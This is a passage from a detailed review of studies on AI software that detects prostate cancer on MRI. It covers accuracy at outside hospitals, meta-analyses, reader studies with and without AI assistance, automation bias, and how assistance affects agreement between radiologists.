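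The reference standard probably favoured the original reports too, because those reports largely determined who had a biopsy and where urologists aimed the needles. If the AI system or a study reader marked a cancer that the report had missed, the mark could count as a false alarm. Saha and colleagues reduced this problem by following men without a cancer diagnosis for at least three years, but a slow-growing tumour can go undetected for longer.

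PI-CAI did not measure how much each of these factors contributed. If consultation explains most of the difference, such a system would be most useful where radiologists work alone. If the reference standard explains most of it, the system may be better than the routine reports. *CONTEXT-PCa* is designed to measure how much clinical context adds to AI that reads prostate MRI.

### Accuracy at other hospitals

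PI-CAI provides little evidence of how well the system works at hospitals unlike the ones that took part. Three of the four test centres had also supplied training scans, one manufacturer's scanners produced 93.4% of the images, and the team excluded poor-quality scans. In their 2025 protocol, Saha and colleagues predict that the system will lose accuracy on more varied scans from 22 other cities.

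PI-CAI also did not test the products that hospitals buy. Saha told UroToday that most companies had declined to enter the challenge. Siemens had entered a research prototype, which did better than the radiologists but differed from the company's commercial software. Siemens has since agreed to have the commercial version tested on the PI-CAI scans. In *Requirements for AI Development and Reporting for MRI Prostate Cancer Detection* (2025), the PI-RADS Steering Committee encourages such tests on open datasets.

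At a new hospital, software may become worse at ranking men by risk, which lowers its AUROC. It may also rank them as well as before but give nearly everyone a higher score, for instance because the scanner produces brighter images. The AUROC then stays the same, but too many men are sent for biopsy if the cut-off isn't adjusted.

Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, found examples of both at six British hospitals. They tested Pi, a commercial product from Lucida Medical that gives a risk score from 1 to 5, on scans of 42 men from each hospital. Lucida funded the study. All the hospitals except Hospital 4 had also supplied earlier scans for training, and the training data included no scans from Hospital 4's scanner model.

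| Hospital | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 100% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 100% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 82% | 74% |
| 4 (new to the software) | 0.92 | 93% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 93% | 71% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 100% | 23% |

The software's good result at the new hospital is encouraging, but only about 14 of the 42 men there had significant cancer. At hospital 6, its AUROC was nearly as high, but the published percentages imply that it flagged 35 of the 42 men and correctly cleared only 7 of the 31 without significant cancer. A higher cut-off would probably have avoided many of these false positives. But a hospital needs biopsy results from its own patients to choose that cut-off, and it may not have them when it installs the software.

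Across all six hospitals, Pi had an AUROC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 67%, compared with 0.95, 99% and 73% for the original radiologists. Giganti and colleagues conclude that the software was non-inferior, but they allowed a loss of up to 0.10 in AUROC. The data were compatible with a loss of 0.078, so the software would have failed under PI-CAI's limit of 0.05.

The comparison also favoured the radiologists. Of the 252 men, 115 had no biopsy because their MRI looked normal, and Giganti and colleagues assumed that none of them had significant cancer. Most had a low PSA density, so the assumption was probably right for nearly all of them. But it meant that the radiologists were automatically correct about all 115, about 90% of the men they correctly cleared, and that the software was wrong whenever it flagged one of the 115.

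Results for a program called ProAI also varied with the source of the scans. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports an AUROC of 0.93 on pooled scans from outside the training centres, but 0.83 on one public collection. The AUROC was 0.92 in later routine use on 1,978 consecutive examinations.

A lower AUROC at a new hospital may mean that men with and without significant cancer are harder to tell apart there, rather than that the software is working badly. In the Norwegian study of mdprostate, Ferreira and colleagues found AUROCs of only 0.739 for the software and 0.763 for the radiologists. Most of the men without significant cancer in that study had a grade group 1 tumour, which can look suspicious on MRI. Without the radiologists' result, readers could easily have mistaken the software's low score for a failure to adapt to a new hospital.

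### Screening in Gothenburg

A Swedish study shows that software can do worse than radiologists even on scans from the hospital that supplied its training data. Fredrik Langkilde and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg trained a network on 1,086 MRI examinations from a screening trial and tested it on 268 others from the same trial and scanner. Ward reports in *AI comes under scrutiny in Swedish prostate MRI study* that the network had an AUROC of 0.83 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.92). At matched sensitivity, its specificity was significantly lower than that of radiologists using PI-RADS version 2.

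This network was not the PI-CAI system, so its result is not direct evidence of how that system would perform in Sweden. An unfamiliar scanner cannot explain the low specificity, but a shortage of training scans may have contributed. The PI-CAI system learned from more than eight times as many scans, and the Gothenburg team used the standard settings of a general-purpose program. The men were also younger than those in PI-CAI (median age 58 versus 66) and took part in screening, where significant cancer is less common.

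Langkilde and colleagues show three typical false alarms, all in men whose scans the radiologists had correctly called negative. The network marked a vein beside the prostate, a well-defined nodule in the transition zone and a distortion caused by gas in the rectum. Such false alarms matter more in screening, where most men are healthy.

The reference standard was stronger than in many studies. All the men had at least three years of follow-up, and 288 had systematic biopsies regardless of what their MRI showed. But some men had no biopsy, including two of the three in the illustrations.

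### A collapse on outside images

Monfared, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images*, report a much steeper fall. They had only 162 T2-weighted images, each a single slice saved as an ordinary picture file, and no diffusion images. They adapted a network pretrained on everyday photographs. The adapted network had an AUROC of 0.905 on 33 held-out images.

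The team then tested the network on 142 slices from Prostate158, a public collection of prostate scans. The AUROC fell to 0.494, no better than guessing. A simpler method that had scored 0.917 on the team's own images fell to 0.277, so it usually ranked slices with cancer below slices without it. Another network classified 137 of the 142 slices as cancer, and yet another classified only 12 as cancer.

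Monfared and colleagues point to differences in scanners, labels and file formats. With so few training images, a network can also learn features that happen to separate the two groups, such as contrast or cropping. These features work on test images from the same source but not on images from other sources.

The paper nevertheless compares the network's 95% sensitivity with an average of 67.5% for five radiologists, and suggests using AI for initial screening. The radiologists read a different set of cases, only eight of them cancers, and the network's figure comes from 21 cancer images in the team's own collection. On the outside images, the network's sensitivity was 50%. This extreme case shows that a high AUROC means little when the test images come from the same small collection as the training images, but it does not show that systems trained on thousands of full scans would fail in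 the same way.

### Pooled comparisons with radiologists

Two meta-analyses, each pooling ten studies, found that AI and radiologists were about equally accurate. They are *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Artificial-intelligence models vs. radiologists in the detection of clinically significant prostate cancer* (Andrade, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026).

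| | Patients | AI's sensitivity | Radiologists' sensitivity | AI's specificity | Radiologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 20,423 | 87% | 85% | 61% | 63% |
| Andrade and colleagues | 2,586 | 90% | 89% | 69% | 60% |

Chen and colleagues found that AI's AUROC was higher than radiologists' by an average of 0.018, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Andrade and colleagues found pooled AUROCs of 0.88 for AI and 0.85 for radiologists. The difference in specificity in their analysis looks larger, but the 95% intervals overlap widely, at 45–85% for AI and 43–75% for radiologists.

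These averages are a poor guide to how any one product will perform. Each of the ten studies in Chen and colleagues' analysis tested a different AI model, and the results varied so much that AI specificity in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between 18% and 100%. The analysis also includes Bayerl and colleagues' Erlangen study, although Chen and colleagues note that it did not directly compare AI with radiologists.

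All the studies in both meta-analyses were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the software on old scans after doctors had decided who needed a biopsy. Pooling the studies reduces chance error but cannot remove a bias they share. Other biases differ in direction. Limiting a study to men who had a biopsy, as in Freiburg, tends to favour the software, while assuming that men without a biopsy have no cancer, as Giganti and colleagues did, tends to favour the radiologists. An average difference near zero could therefore hide a real advantage for either side.

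### Larger and prospective tests

The follow-up to PI-CAI should show more clearly how accuracy changes between hospitals. Saha and colleagues plan to train a new version of the French team's algorithm on 18,371 examinations from 14 countries. The new version takes four to seven minutes per scan, compared with about 30 for the original five algorithms combined. They will test it on 2,010 men from three trials at hospitals that supplied no training scans. One trial covers men with suspected cancer in 11 countries, and the other two are screening trials in Stockholm and London. In December 2025, Saha described the study as still under way.

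Between 33% and 67% of the men in each of these trials have no biopsy result. The main test is therefore whether the software agrees with the final diagnosis as often as an average radiologist would, within a margin of five percentage points. For men without a biopsy, the final diagnosis is the one that at least two expert radiologists agree on.

This test is easy to pass when cancer is rare. The protocol gives the share of men with significant cancer as 30%, 17% and 4% in the three trials. Software that called every man negative would therefore agree with the diagnosis in about 70%, 83% and 96% of cases, while the protocol requires agreement of clearly more than 62.5%, 69.6% and 68.0%. Saha and colleagues choose the cut-off that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which should prevent such an extreme result. Still, the sensitivity and specificity they also plan to report will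 be more informative than whether the software passes.

PARADIGM, a prospective trial led by University College London, addresses the missing biopsies more directly. It will enrol 500 men over 18 months, according to HospiMedica's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation*. A radiologist and an AI system will read each scan independently, and doctors will biopsy any lesion that either of them marks, so the trial can confirm cancers that only the AI finds.

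## Sixty-one readers with and without AI assistance

PI-CAI compared an AI system with radiologists who worked without it. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) gave 61 readers the same system, a combination of five algorithms, as an aid (*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*). The readers came from 53 centres in 17 countries and had a median of five years' experience with prostate MRI. Eighteen were still in residency, and 34 said they met the European criteria for experts.

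The scans came from 360 men, 122 of whom had clinically significant cancer. All were PI-CAI test scans that readers in the earlier study had not scored. The team divided them into six sets of 60, and 8 to 11 readers scored each set twice, four weeks apart. In the first session, each reader had the AI's output for half of the scans. In the second, they had it for the other half, and the scans were in a new order. If everyone had started without AI, any practice gained in the first session would have made the AI look more helpful than it was. Each reader scored every scan in their set once with AI and once without, which produced 3,660 pairs of readings.

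The readers always had the biparametric images and the man's age, PSA, prostate volume and PSA density. In the assisted readings, they also saw a map of suspicious areas laid over the T2-weighted images and an overall score from 1 to 10 for each man. They assigned PI-RADS categories and rated each man's likelihood of significant cancer from 0 to 100. Twilt and colleagues used the likelihood ratings to calculate the AUROC.

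### The AI's ten-point scale

The system's original output runs from 0 to 100. The team converted it to a score from 1 to 10 using 420 other PI-CAI scans. The tenth of those scans with the lowest outputs scored 1, the next tenth scored 2, and so on. The score is therefore a rank, not a probability. Among the 360 test scans, each score was given to between 7% and 14% of the men.

In the test group, 137 men had a score of 7 or more. Only 122 men had significant cancer, so a system that ranked the men perfectly would have given every man with significant cancer at least a 7. A score of 5 or 6 is in the middle of the scale, but from an accurate system it means a below-average risk. A reader who treated it like a PI-RADS category 3 would probably overestimate the risk. The readers had a guide to the scale and practised on six example scans.

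### Accuracy with and without AI

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.033 (0.018–0.049) |
| Sensitivity, category 3 or above | 94.3% | 96.8% | 2.5 points (1.1–3.9) |
| Specificity, category 3 or above | 46.7% | 50.1% | 3.4 points (0.8–6.0) |

All three gains were statistically significant. The AI alone had an AUROC of 0.947, so assistance closed about half the gap between the readers' AUROC and the AI's.

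With AI assistance, an average reader scoring all 360 men would find 118 of the 122 significant cancers instead of 115. The paper also reports ten fewer false alarms, although a 3.4-point rise in specificity among 238 men comes to about eight. The number of flagged men with grade group 1 cancer stayed at 35.

If only categories 4 and 5 count as positive, and not category 3, the published figures still imply that sensitivity rose from about 85% to 88% and specificity from about 73% to 76%. Smaller studies have found larger benefits. Twilt and colleagues cite a 16-reader study by Sun and colleagues in which specificity rose from 57.7% to 71.7%.

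The readers often suspected cancer even with AI, putting an average of 66% of the men in category 3 or above, compared with 67% without it. Both figures were higher than the 53% (189 of 360 men) in the original hospital reports. The radiologists who wrote those reports had contrast images and worked in familiar surroundings, while the study included many less experienced readers.

The non-experts gained more than the experts:

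| Gain with AI (95% interval) | 34 experts | 27 non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.018 (0.001–0.034) | 0.053 (0.028–0.078) |
| Sensitivity | 1.5 points (0.3–3.3) | 3.7 points (1.3–6.2) |
| Specificity | 2.8 points (0–5.6) | 4.3 points (0.4–9.0) |

Among the 360 men, this amounts to four or five more cancers found and about ten fewer false alarms for non-experts, and about two more cancers and seven fewer false alarms for experts. Non-experts had a higher AUROC with AI than experts had without it. Experts had less room to improve, and the team did not test whether the two groups' gains differed significantly. The intervals for sensitivity and specificity overlap widely.

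### Which scores changed

In 1,195 of the 3,660 pairs (33%), the reader gave the man a different category with AI than without it. The assisted score was higher in 566 pairs and lower in 629. In 278 pairs, the reader scored the scan negative (category 1 or 2) without AI and positive with it, and in 330 the reverse was true. The assisted reading came first in half of all pairs, so a different score doesn't necessarily mean that the reader changed their mind.

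The differences depended on the AI's score. When it was below 5, readers used categories 1 and 2 more often with AI than without. When it was 7 or more, they used categories 4 and 5 more often. At scores of 4 to 6, they used category 3 more often. Its share rose from 26% to 27% at an AI score of 4, from 27% to 30% at 5, and from 24% to 29% at 6. Readers may have taken the middle of the AI's scale to mean uncertainty. The effect is small, at roughly 30 extra readings, and the total number of category 3 readings fell slightly, from 744 to 724.

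Twilt and colleagues write that the 608 switches between negative and positive probably altered the decision about biopsy. That is likely for the 203 in which a reader scored 1 or 2 in one reading and 4 or 5 in the other. The remaining 405 were between categories 1–2 and category 3. For these categories, European guidelines base the next step largely on PSA density, so some of the switches would have changed nothing for the patient.

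With AI assistance, the share of scans in categories 1 and 2 that came from men with significant cancer fell from 6% to 3%. Readers missed a significant cancer in about 72 readings without AI and about 39 with it. Twilt and colleagues suggest that doctors could more confidently discharge men at such low risk. But the readers reached that low risk by clearing only about a third of the men.

The paper gives the cancer rate for each type of change, which makes it possible to estimate how many switches were right when category 3 and above counts as positive:

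| | Men with significant cancer | Men without it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only with AI | 54 (corrective) | 224 (harmful) |
| Positive only without AI | 21 (harmful) | 309 (corrective) |
| Net gain in correct readings | 33 | 85 |

About 363 switches were therefore corrective and 245 harmful. Most of the harmful switches were new false alarms. The 21 that led to missed cancers were more serious, and they make up about half of the 39 cancers that readers missed with AI. In all 21, the same reader had flagged the man when reading without AI, in 12 of them with a score of 4 or 5.

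### The missing control for re-reading

Some of these differences would have occurred without AI, but Twilt and colleagues could not determine how many because no group in their study read the scans twice unaided.

Other studies suggest that the number is large. The 33% of scores that differed, and the kappa of 0.56 that the published counts imply, both fall within the range Smith and colleagues found when radiologists rescored lesions without AI. But those lesions had all looked suspicious, and readers should be more consistent on a mix that includes clearly normal scans.

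Jóźwiak, Sobecki and Lorenc (2023), in *Intraobserver and Interobserver Agreement between Six Radiologists Describing mpMRI Features*, found a similar level of inconsistency with PI-RADS version 2.1. Six radiologists scored the same 32 lesions twice, two weeks apart, and agreed only moderately with their own earlier categories. Those with more than ten years' experience generally described lesion features less consistently than the others.

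The interval between readings also seems to matter. In a Naples study, *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026) showed readers the output of a different system immediately after their unaided score, and only 35 of 600 scores changed. Readers may be reluctant to revise a score they have just given, but an immediate second reading also leaves no time for their scoring to vary for reasons unrelated to the AI.

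Inconsistency cannot explain everything that Twilt and colleagues found. Suppose the AI had no influence at all. It would then be arbitrary which of a reader's two scores carried the label "with AI". Among pairs with one score of 3 and one of 4, for instance, significant cancer would be about as common when the 4 came from the assisted reading as when it came from the unaided one. The actual cancer rates differ:

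| The reader's two scores | Higher score with AI: pairs | With significant cancer | Higher score without AI: pairs | With significant cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3 | 185 | 14% | 220 | 4% |
| 1–2 and 4 | 74 | 27% | 85 | 12% |
| 1–2 and 5 | 19 | 42% | 25 | 8% |
| 3 and 4 | 146 | 27% | 160 | 19% |
| 3 and 5 | 43 | 49% | 44 | 18% |
| 4 and 5 | 99 | 67% | 95 | 60% |

In every row, the higher score was more often justified when the reader had given it with AI. The individual percentages are rough because some groups are small and several readers scored each scan. But the differences all go in the same direction, and readers' scores shifted towards the AI's own, so the AI very likely influenced readers and improved their judgement on average. The difference is smallest between categories 4 and 5, probably because those categories differ mainly in lesion size.

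The comparison of average accuracy is also sound without the extra control group, because inconsistency affects assisted and unaided readings alike. It moves scores in both directions, and over thousands of readings the effects mostly cancel out. The number of individual switches the AI caused remains uncertain. Explaining the improvement requires at least 118 beneficial switches, the sum of the net gains of 33 and 85. The other 490 switches could be due to inconsistency, the AI, or both.

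### Automation bias

The readers moved towards an AI that was more accurate than they were, which is not necessarily automation bias. Their accuracy rose, but this does not show that they used the AI sensibly. A reader who copied every AI score without looking at the scans would have accepted all of the AI's mistakes and still had an AUROC of 0.947, higher than the assisted readers achieved.

The article does not show separately how scores changed on scans where the AI was wrong. That would require defining a wrong output, because the readers saw a score from 1 to 10 with no cutoff between negative and positive. A score of 2 for a man with significant cancer is clearly an error, but a 6 for a man without it is harder to classify.

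The total number of harmful switches can therefore be estimated, but not the number that the AI caused. Some of the 224 new false alarms may have come from readers who accepted a high AI score for a healthy man. Others may have come from readers who were more suspicious that day, even though the AI gave a low score. Similarly, in each of the 21 missed cancers, the reader may have dropped a correct suspicion because the AI marked nothing, or may have overlooked a lesion that the AI had marked. Automation bias could account for anywhere from none to all of the 245 harmful switches.

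On 114 of the 360 scans, no reader switched between negative and positive. On the others, one to seven of the 8 to 11 readers did. If seven readers of a scan switched in the same direction, the AI is a more likely cause than chance. Researchers could compare such scans with the AI's score and the biopsy result to find out whether a wrong output had misled several readers. The article does not report this comparison.

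### Why assisted readers trailed the AI

If readers had combined their own judgement with the AI's in the best way, they should have done at least as well as the AI alone. They did worse, mainly because they raised more false alarms. In the full set of 1,000 PI-CAI test scans, which includes these 360, the AI cleared 68.9% of men without significant cancer at a sensitivity of 96.1%. The assisted readers had almost the same sensitivity but cleared only 50.1%, a difference of about 45 men among the 238 without significant cancer.

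Most of the false positives that readers made without AI also occurred with it. The published figures imply about 1,290 false positives in the unaided readings, and in about 980 of these the same reader also flagged the man when using AI. The AI probably also scored some of these men as suspicious, so not all 980 were cases of a reader overruling a correct low score.

Twilt and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow the AI's recommendations but keep their own incorrect detections for fear of missing a cancer. With AI, non-experts had higher sensitivity than experts, assisted or not, but their specificity remained below that of unaided experts. This pattern fits the explanation, since it would occur if readers added the AI's findings to their own and removed few. The researchers did not ask readers for their reasons or report how often readers rejected a low AI score.

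This caution is partly reasonable, because most doctors consider a missed cancer worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The display may also have encouraged it. Readers can inspect and judge a lesion that the AI marks, but when it marks nothing, the display doesn't show why a dark area they can see should be dismissed.

Twilt and colleagues also think readers might have benefited more with longer training in interpreting the score. Six practice scans gave them little chance to learn when the AI is reliable, and the paper mentions no feedback on the diagnosis.

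Another option they raise is to let the AI decide alone when it is very confident. They simulated this a year later in *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2026), using the 400 scans and 62 radiologists from the original PI-CAI comparison. The AI decided 195 of the scans, and the radiologists' existing scores decided the rest. Overall specificity rose from 57.7% to 69.2%, or about 31 fewer false alarms, while sensitivity stayed almost the same (89.4% and 89.0%).

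This gain in specificity is much larger than the gain from assistance, although the scans and most of the conditions differed. Under this arrangement, readers cannot keep a false positive that the AI has confidently rejected, but they also cannot catch the AI's mistakes on those scans. The AI's sensitivity and specificity were both 94.7%, so it was wrong about roughly ten of the 195 men.

### Familiar scans

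The AI assisted readers under conditions that favoured it. Of the 360 scans, 286 came from the three Dutch centres that had also supplied its training data. Twilt and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a group of patients in which the system had already performed well, and that they did not test it elsewhere.

The remaining 74 scans came from Trondheim in Norway, which had contributed no scans to the training or to the set of 420 used to define the ten-point scale. The AI gave 17 of these 74 men (23%) a score of 10, but only 5 of the 76 men (7%) at one of the Dutch centres, where significant cancer was slightly more common (42% against 39%). High-grade tumours were more frequent in Trondheim, which may explain much of the difference. Still, a score given to the top tenth of men in one group can be given to a much larger share of another.

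If the AI made more mistakes at another hospital, readers who followed it as readily as these 61 did would benefit less from it and might do worse than they would without it.

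## The Naples study and whether assistance makes readers agree

In the Naples study, Ponsiglione and colleagues had six readers score the scans of 100 men unaided. Right after scoring each scan, the readers looked at the output of the commercial Siemens software and scored the scan again, whereas Twilt and colleagues' readers waited four weeks between readings. Every changed score in the Naples study was therefore a change of mind made while the scan was still on the screen.

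Two of the six readers were experts who had read more than 1,000 prostate scans, two were mid-level radiologists who had read 400 to 1,000, and two were residents. All worked at a specialist centre for urological cancer. They had contrast images, which the software does not use, and they knew each man's age, PSA and PSA density. Twenty-six of the men had significant cancer. The team relied on two years of follow-up to rule it out in 22 others.

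### Agreement and accuracy in Naples

The table gives Fleiss' kappa for the six readers. The rows for single categories treat each score as either that category or any other.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All categories | 0.584 | 0.573 |
| Category 2 | 0.680 | 0.660 |
| Category 3 | 0.186 | 0.133 |
| Category 4 | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| Category 5 | 0.735 | 0.720 |

The 95% intervals overlap in every row, so the small falls in agreement may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the software made the readers agree more. Agreement on category 3 was poor throughout. The published sensitivities and specificities imply that about 9% of the unaided scores were 3s. At the unaided kappa of 0.186, if one reader gave a man a 3, another reader had about a 26% chance of doing the same. With AI, the chance was about 21%.

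Accuracy hardly changed either. The AUROC was 0.86 without AI and 0.87 with it. With category 3 and above counted as positive, specificity stayed at 73% and sensitivity fell from 89% to 87%. The residents' sensitivity fell most, from 83% to 79%. None of these differences was statistically significant. But the study included only 26 cancers, too few to detect a gain in sensitivity as small as the 2.5 points that Twilt and colleagues found.

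The readers also rated each man's likelihood of significant cancer from 0 to 100. The residents' ratings rose by about 9% after they saw the software's output, a significant increase, while the other readers' ratings rose by about 3%. Yet the residents changed more PI-RADS scores from positive to negative than from negative to positive.

### Thirty-five changed scores

The readers changed 35 of their 600 scores, or about 6%. The residents made 19 of the changes, the mid-level readers 9 and the experts 7. One of the two experts made all 7 expert changes.

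| Change after seeing the AI | Residents | Mid-level | Experts | All | With significant cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered from a positive score | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| Raised from category 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Other | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 | Not reported |

Ponsiglione and colleagues see a possible risk of automation bias in the eight upgrades. Only one was in a man with significant cancer, so the other seven could have led to needless biopsies.

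The downgrades could do more harm, because a man whose score drops to 2 may not have a biopsy. Five of the 15 downgrades were for men with significant cancer, three with grade group 2 and two with a higher grade. In one case, a resident gave a lesion in the left peripheral zone a 3, then lowered it to 2 after seeing the software's output. Biopsy found a grade group 3 cancer. The resident had been right to suspect cancer but gave up that judgement, which is the pattern that defines automation bias.

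The paper describes the downgrades as starting from scores above 3, but both of its illustrated examples went from 3 to 2. The fall in sensitivity also matches a net loss of four cancers among the 156 readings of men with cancer, so most or all of the 15 downgrades probably changed a reading from positive to negative. If all of them did, the readers made 11 corrective changes (ten false alarms dropped and one cancer gained) and 12 harmful ones (seven false alarms added and five cancers lost).

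The downgrades also do not suggest that the software helped readers pick out harmless lesions. In the published figures, about a quarter of all the scores of 3 that readers gave without the software were for men with significant cancer, compared with a third of the downgraded scores.

These counts are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 0% to 53% for one cancer in eight upgrades, and 12% to 62% for five cancers in 15 downgrades. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume each reading came from a different man. In another of the paper's examples, both mid-level readers and a resident lowered the same benign lesion from 3 to 2, so one man accounts for three of the 15 downgrades.

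PSA density would protect some of the men whose scores fell. The team simulated a rule that sends a man to biopsy if he is in category 3 or above, or if his PSA density is at least 0.15. Under that rule, a man with a high density still gets a biopsy if a reader wrongly lowers his score from 3 to 2. Without AI, the rule found a slightly larger number of significant cancers than the other strategies the team tried, but it also required more biopsies.

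### Why so few scores changed

The share of scores that changed in Naples was less than a fifth of that in Twilt and colleagues' study. Timing probably explains much of the gap. The second reading in Naples immediately followed the first, so scores had little chance to vary through ordinary inconsistency, and changing one meant overruling a judgement the reader had just made.

Readers seem to revise few scores in a single sitting, even when the new information doesn't come from AI. In *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI in prostate cancer* (Russo, Bottazzi and colleagues, 2026), five radiologists in Rome scored biparametric scans and saw the contrast images immediately afterwards. They changed 36 of 865 scores (4%). But under the PI-RADS rules, contrast images can change only a few scores, so reluctance to revise isn't the only reason the figure is low.

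Four radiologists at Acibadem University in Istanbul followed the same procedure as those in Naples, with a later version of the Siemens software and biparametric scans of 153 men. They changed only six of 612 scores, and their Fleiss' kappa stayed at about 0.4. They had less reason to follow the software, which on its own had an AUROC of 0.756 on these scans, compared with 0.917 for the most experienced radiologist and 0.78 to 0.85 for the other three. Readers may be right to ignore a tool that is less accurate than they are.

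An immediate second reading also limits how much agreement can change. Six readers form 15 pairs, so the Naples study compared 1,500 pairs of scores. Each score belongs to five pairs, so 35 changed scores could create or break at most 175 matches, about 12% of the pairs compared. In practice, the changes that increased agreement and those that reduced it nearly cancelled out.

Studies with a washout period do not have this limit, and ordinary inconsistency lowers agreement in both their assisted and unaided readings. They are therefore the fairer test of whether AI makes readers agree.

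### Studies with a gap between readings

The clearest contrast with Naples comes from an earlier prototype of the same software. In *A Novel Deep Learning Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis System Improves the Accuracy* (Winkel, Tong and colleagues, 2021), seven board-certified radiologists read 100 biparametric scans from a public collection twice, at least two weeks apart. Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.36 (p = 0.003) with categories 4 and 5 counted as positive, and from 0.33 to 0.41 with category 3 included.

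AuntMinnieEurope's *Can AI help to improve radiologist accuracy in prostate MRI?* (2021) describes how the team balanced the order of reading with and without AI, as Twilt and colleagues later did. In the first session, four readers used AI for the first 50 scans but not the rest, and the other three did the reverse. All seven switched in the second session. Two Siemens employees were on the team.

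Ponsiglione and colleagues suggest that their result differs because Winkel and colleagues used a washout period, an older version of PI-RADS, and a consensus of three radiologists as the reference standard. The reference standard cannot explain the difference in kappa, because agreement between readers is calculated without it. The washout period is a more plausible explanation.

Two novices in Harbin, China, who had read only 20 to 50 prostate scans before, also agreed with each other more when they used AI. In *AI-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Using Biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1*, Li, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested software from the scanner manufacturer United Imaging on 646 men, with four weeks between readings and a balanced reading order. The novices' kappa rose from 0.582 to 0.700 when category 3 and above counted as positive, and from 0.654 to 0.741 when category 4 and above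 did.

Other studies with a gap found little or no gain. *Biparametric prostate MRI* (Cipollari, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2022) compared an experienced radiologist in Rome with one who had three months' experience of prostate imaging. They used Quantib Prostate, which colours suspicious areas on the T2-weighted image and leaves the PI-RADS category to the reader. The weighted kappa between the two radiologists rose from 0.38 to 0.41.

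Agreement also reached 0.41 when the readers had no AI but measured each lesion's ADC and divided it by that of normal tissue, so this simple measurement improved agreement as much as the software did. Even the small gain is doubtful, because the readers always used the software last, and the team thinks the novice probably improved during the study. The paper is also unclear about whether both readers used all three methods on all 170 men or each method on a different third of them. If each method was used on a different third, differences between the groups could account for the gain.

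*Bridging the experience gap in prostate multiparametric magnetic resonance imaging* (Forookhi, Laschena and colleagues, 2023) tested Quantib with four less experienced readers. Kappa rose for two of them (from 0.673 to 0.736 and from 0.586 to 0.613) and fell for the other two (from 0.628 to 0.483 and from 0.603 to 0.292). The average fell from 0.62 to 0.53, although Forookhi and colleagues conclude that the software could help such readers agree.

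In the second part of their study, after a gap of 45 days, Russo and colleagues gave their five radiologists the output of Pi, the Lucida product. Some of the paper's authors work for Lucida. On the 127 scans that the software could process, Fleiss' kappa was 0.58 without AI and 0.61 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Kappa stayed nearly constant even though the radiologists' readings changed substantially. Their average specificity rose from 59.7% to 67.8% and their average sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 84.5%, so the average reader raised about six fewer false alarms and missed three more of the 53 significant cancers. Specificity varied less between readers than before, but sensitivity varied more, with one reader's falling from 87% to 74%.

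| Study | Readers | Gap | Kappa without AI | Kappa with AI | What kappa measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponsiglione and colleagues | 6, mixed | None | 0.58 | 0.57 | All categories |
| Istanbul | 4, mixed | None | about 0.4 | about 0.4 | All categories |
| Winkel and colleagues, 2021 | 7, board-certified | 2 weeks or more | 0.22 | 0.36 | Category 4 or above |
| Li and colleagues | 2 novices | 4 weeks | 0.58 | 0.70 | Category 3 or above |
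| Cipollari and colleagues | 1 novice, 1 experienced | 3 weeks or more | 0.38 | 0.41 | Lesion scores, weighted |
| Russo and colleagues | 5, mixed | 45 days | 0.58 | 0.61 | Category 3 or above |

Readers who agree less at the start have more room to improve, which may have helped in Winkel and colleagues' study. But the readers in Istanbul and in Cipollari and colleagues' study also started low and gained little or nothing, while the Harbin novices started much higher and gained 0.12. These starting values are only roughly comparable because the studies calculated kappa differently.

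Assistance does not always make inexperienced readers agree more, either. Agreement rose among the Harbin novices, but it fell for two of Forookhi and colleagues' four readers, and the Naples residents' agreement with each other fell from a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.862 to 0.842.

Differences in study design fit the results somewhat better. Neither study with an immediate second reading found a gain, and the two clearest gains in the table came from studies with both a washout period and a balanced order. This could still be a coincidence, since there were so few studies and they tested four different products. What the software displays may also matter. The prototype that Winkel and colleagues tested gave readers a PI-RADS category they could adopt, whereas Quantib showed colours, and readers still had to choose a category themselves.

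### Agreement through shared errors

Readers who all follow the same software will agree with each other more, whether or not the software is right. Suppose two radiologists judge the same 100 men, 50 with significant cancer and 50 without. Each radiologist correctly classifies 80% of the men in each group, and their errors are independent. The table compares their unaided readings with the readings they would give if both copied the software.

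| | Unaided | Both copy software that is 80% accurate | Both copy software that is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 80 | 70 |
| Only one right | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| Each reader's accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |

If both radiologists copy the software, kappa rises from 0.36 to 1, even when accuracy falls. The number of men whom both get wrong rises from 4 to 20 or 30. Without AI, the radiologists would have disagreed about 32 of the 36 men whom at least one of them got wrong, which would have alerted them to a possible error. They lose this check when both copy the software, because they never disagree.

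For any yes-or-no judgement by two readers, the share of men whom both get wrong follows from their average accuracy and how often they disagree:

both wrong = (1 − average accuracy) − disagreement / 2

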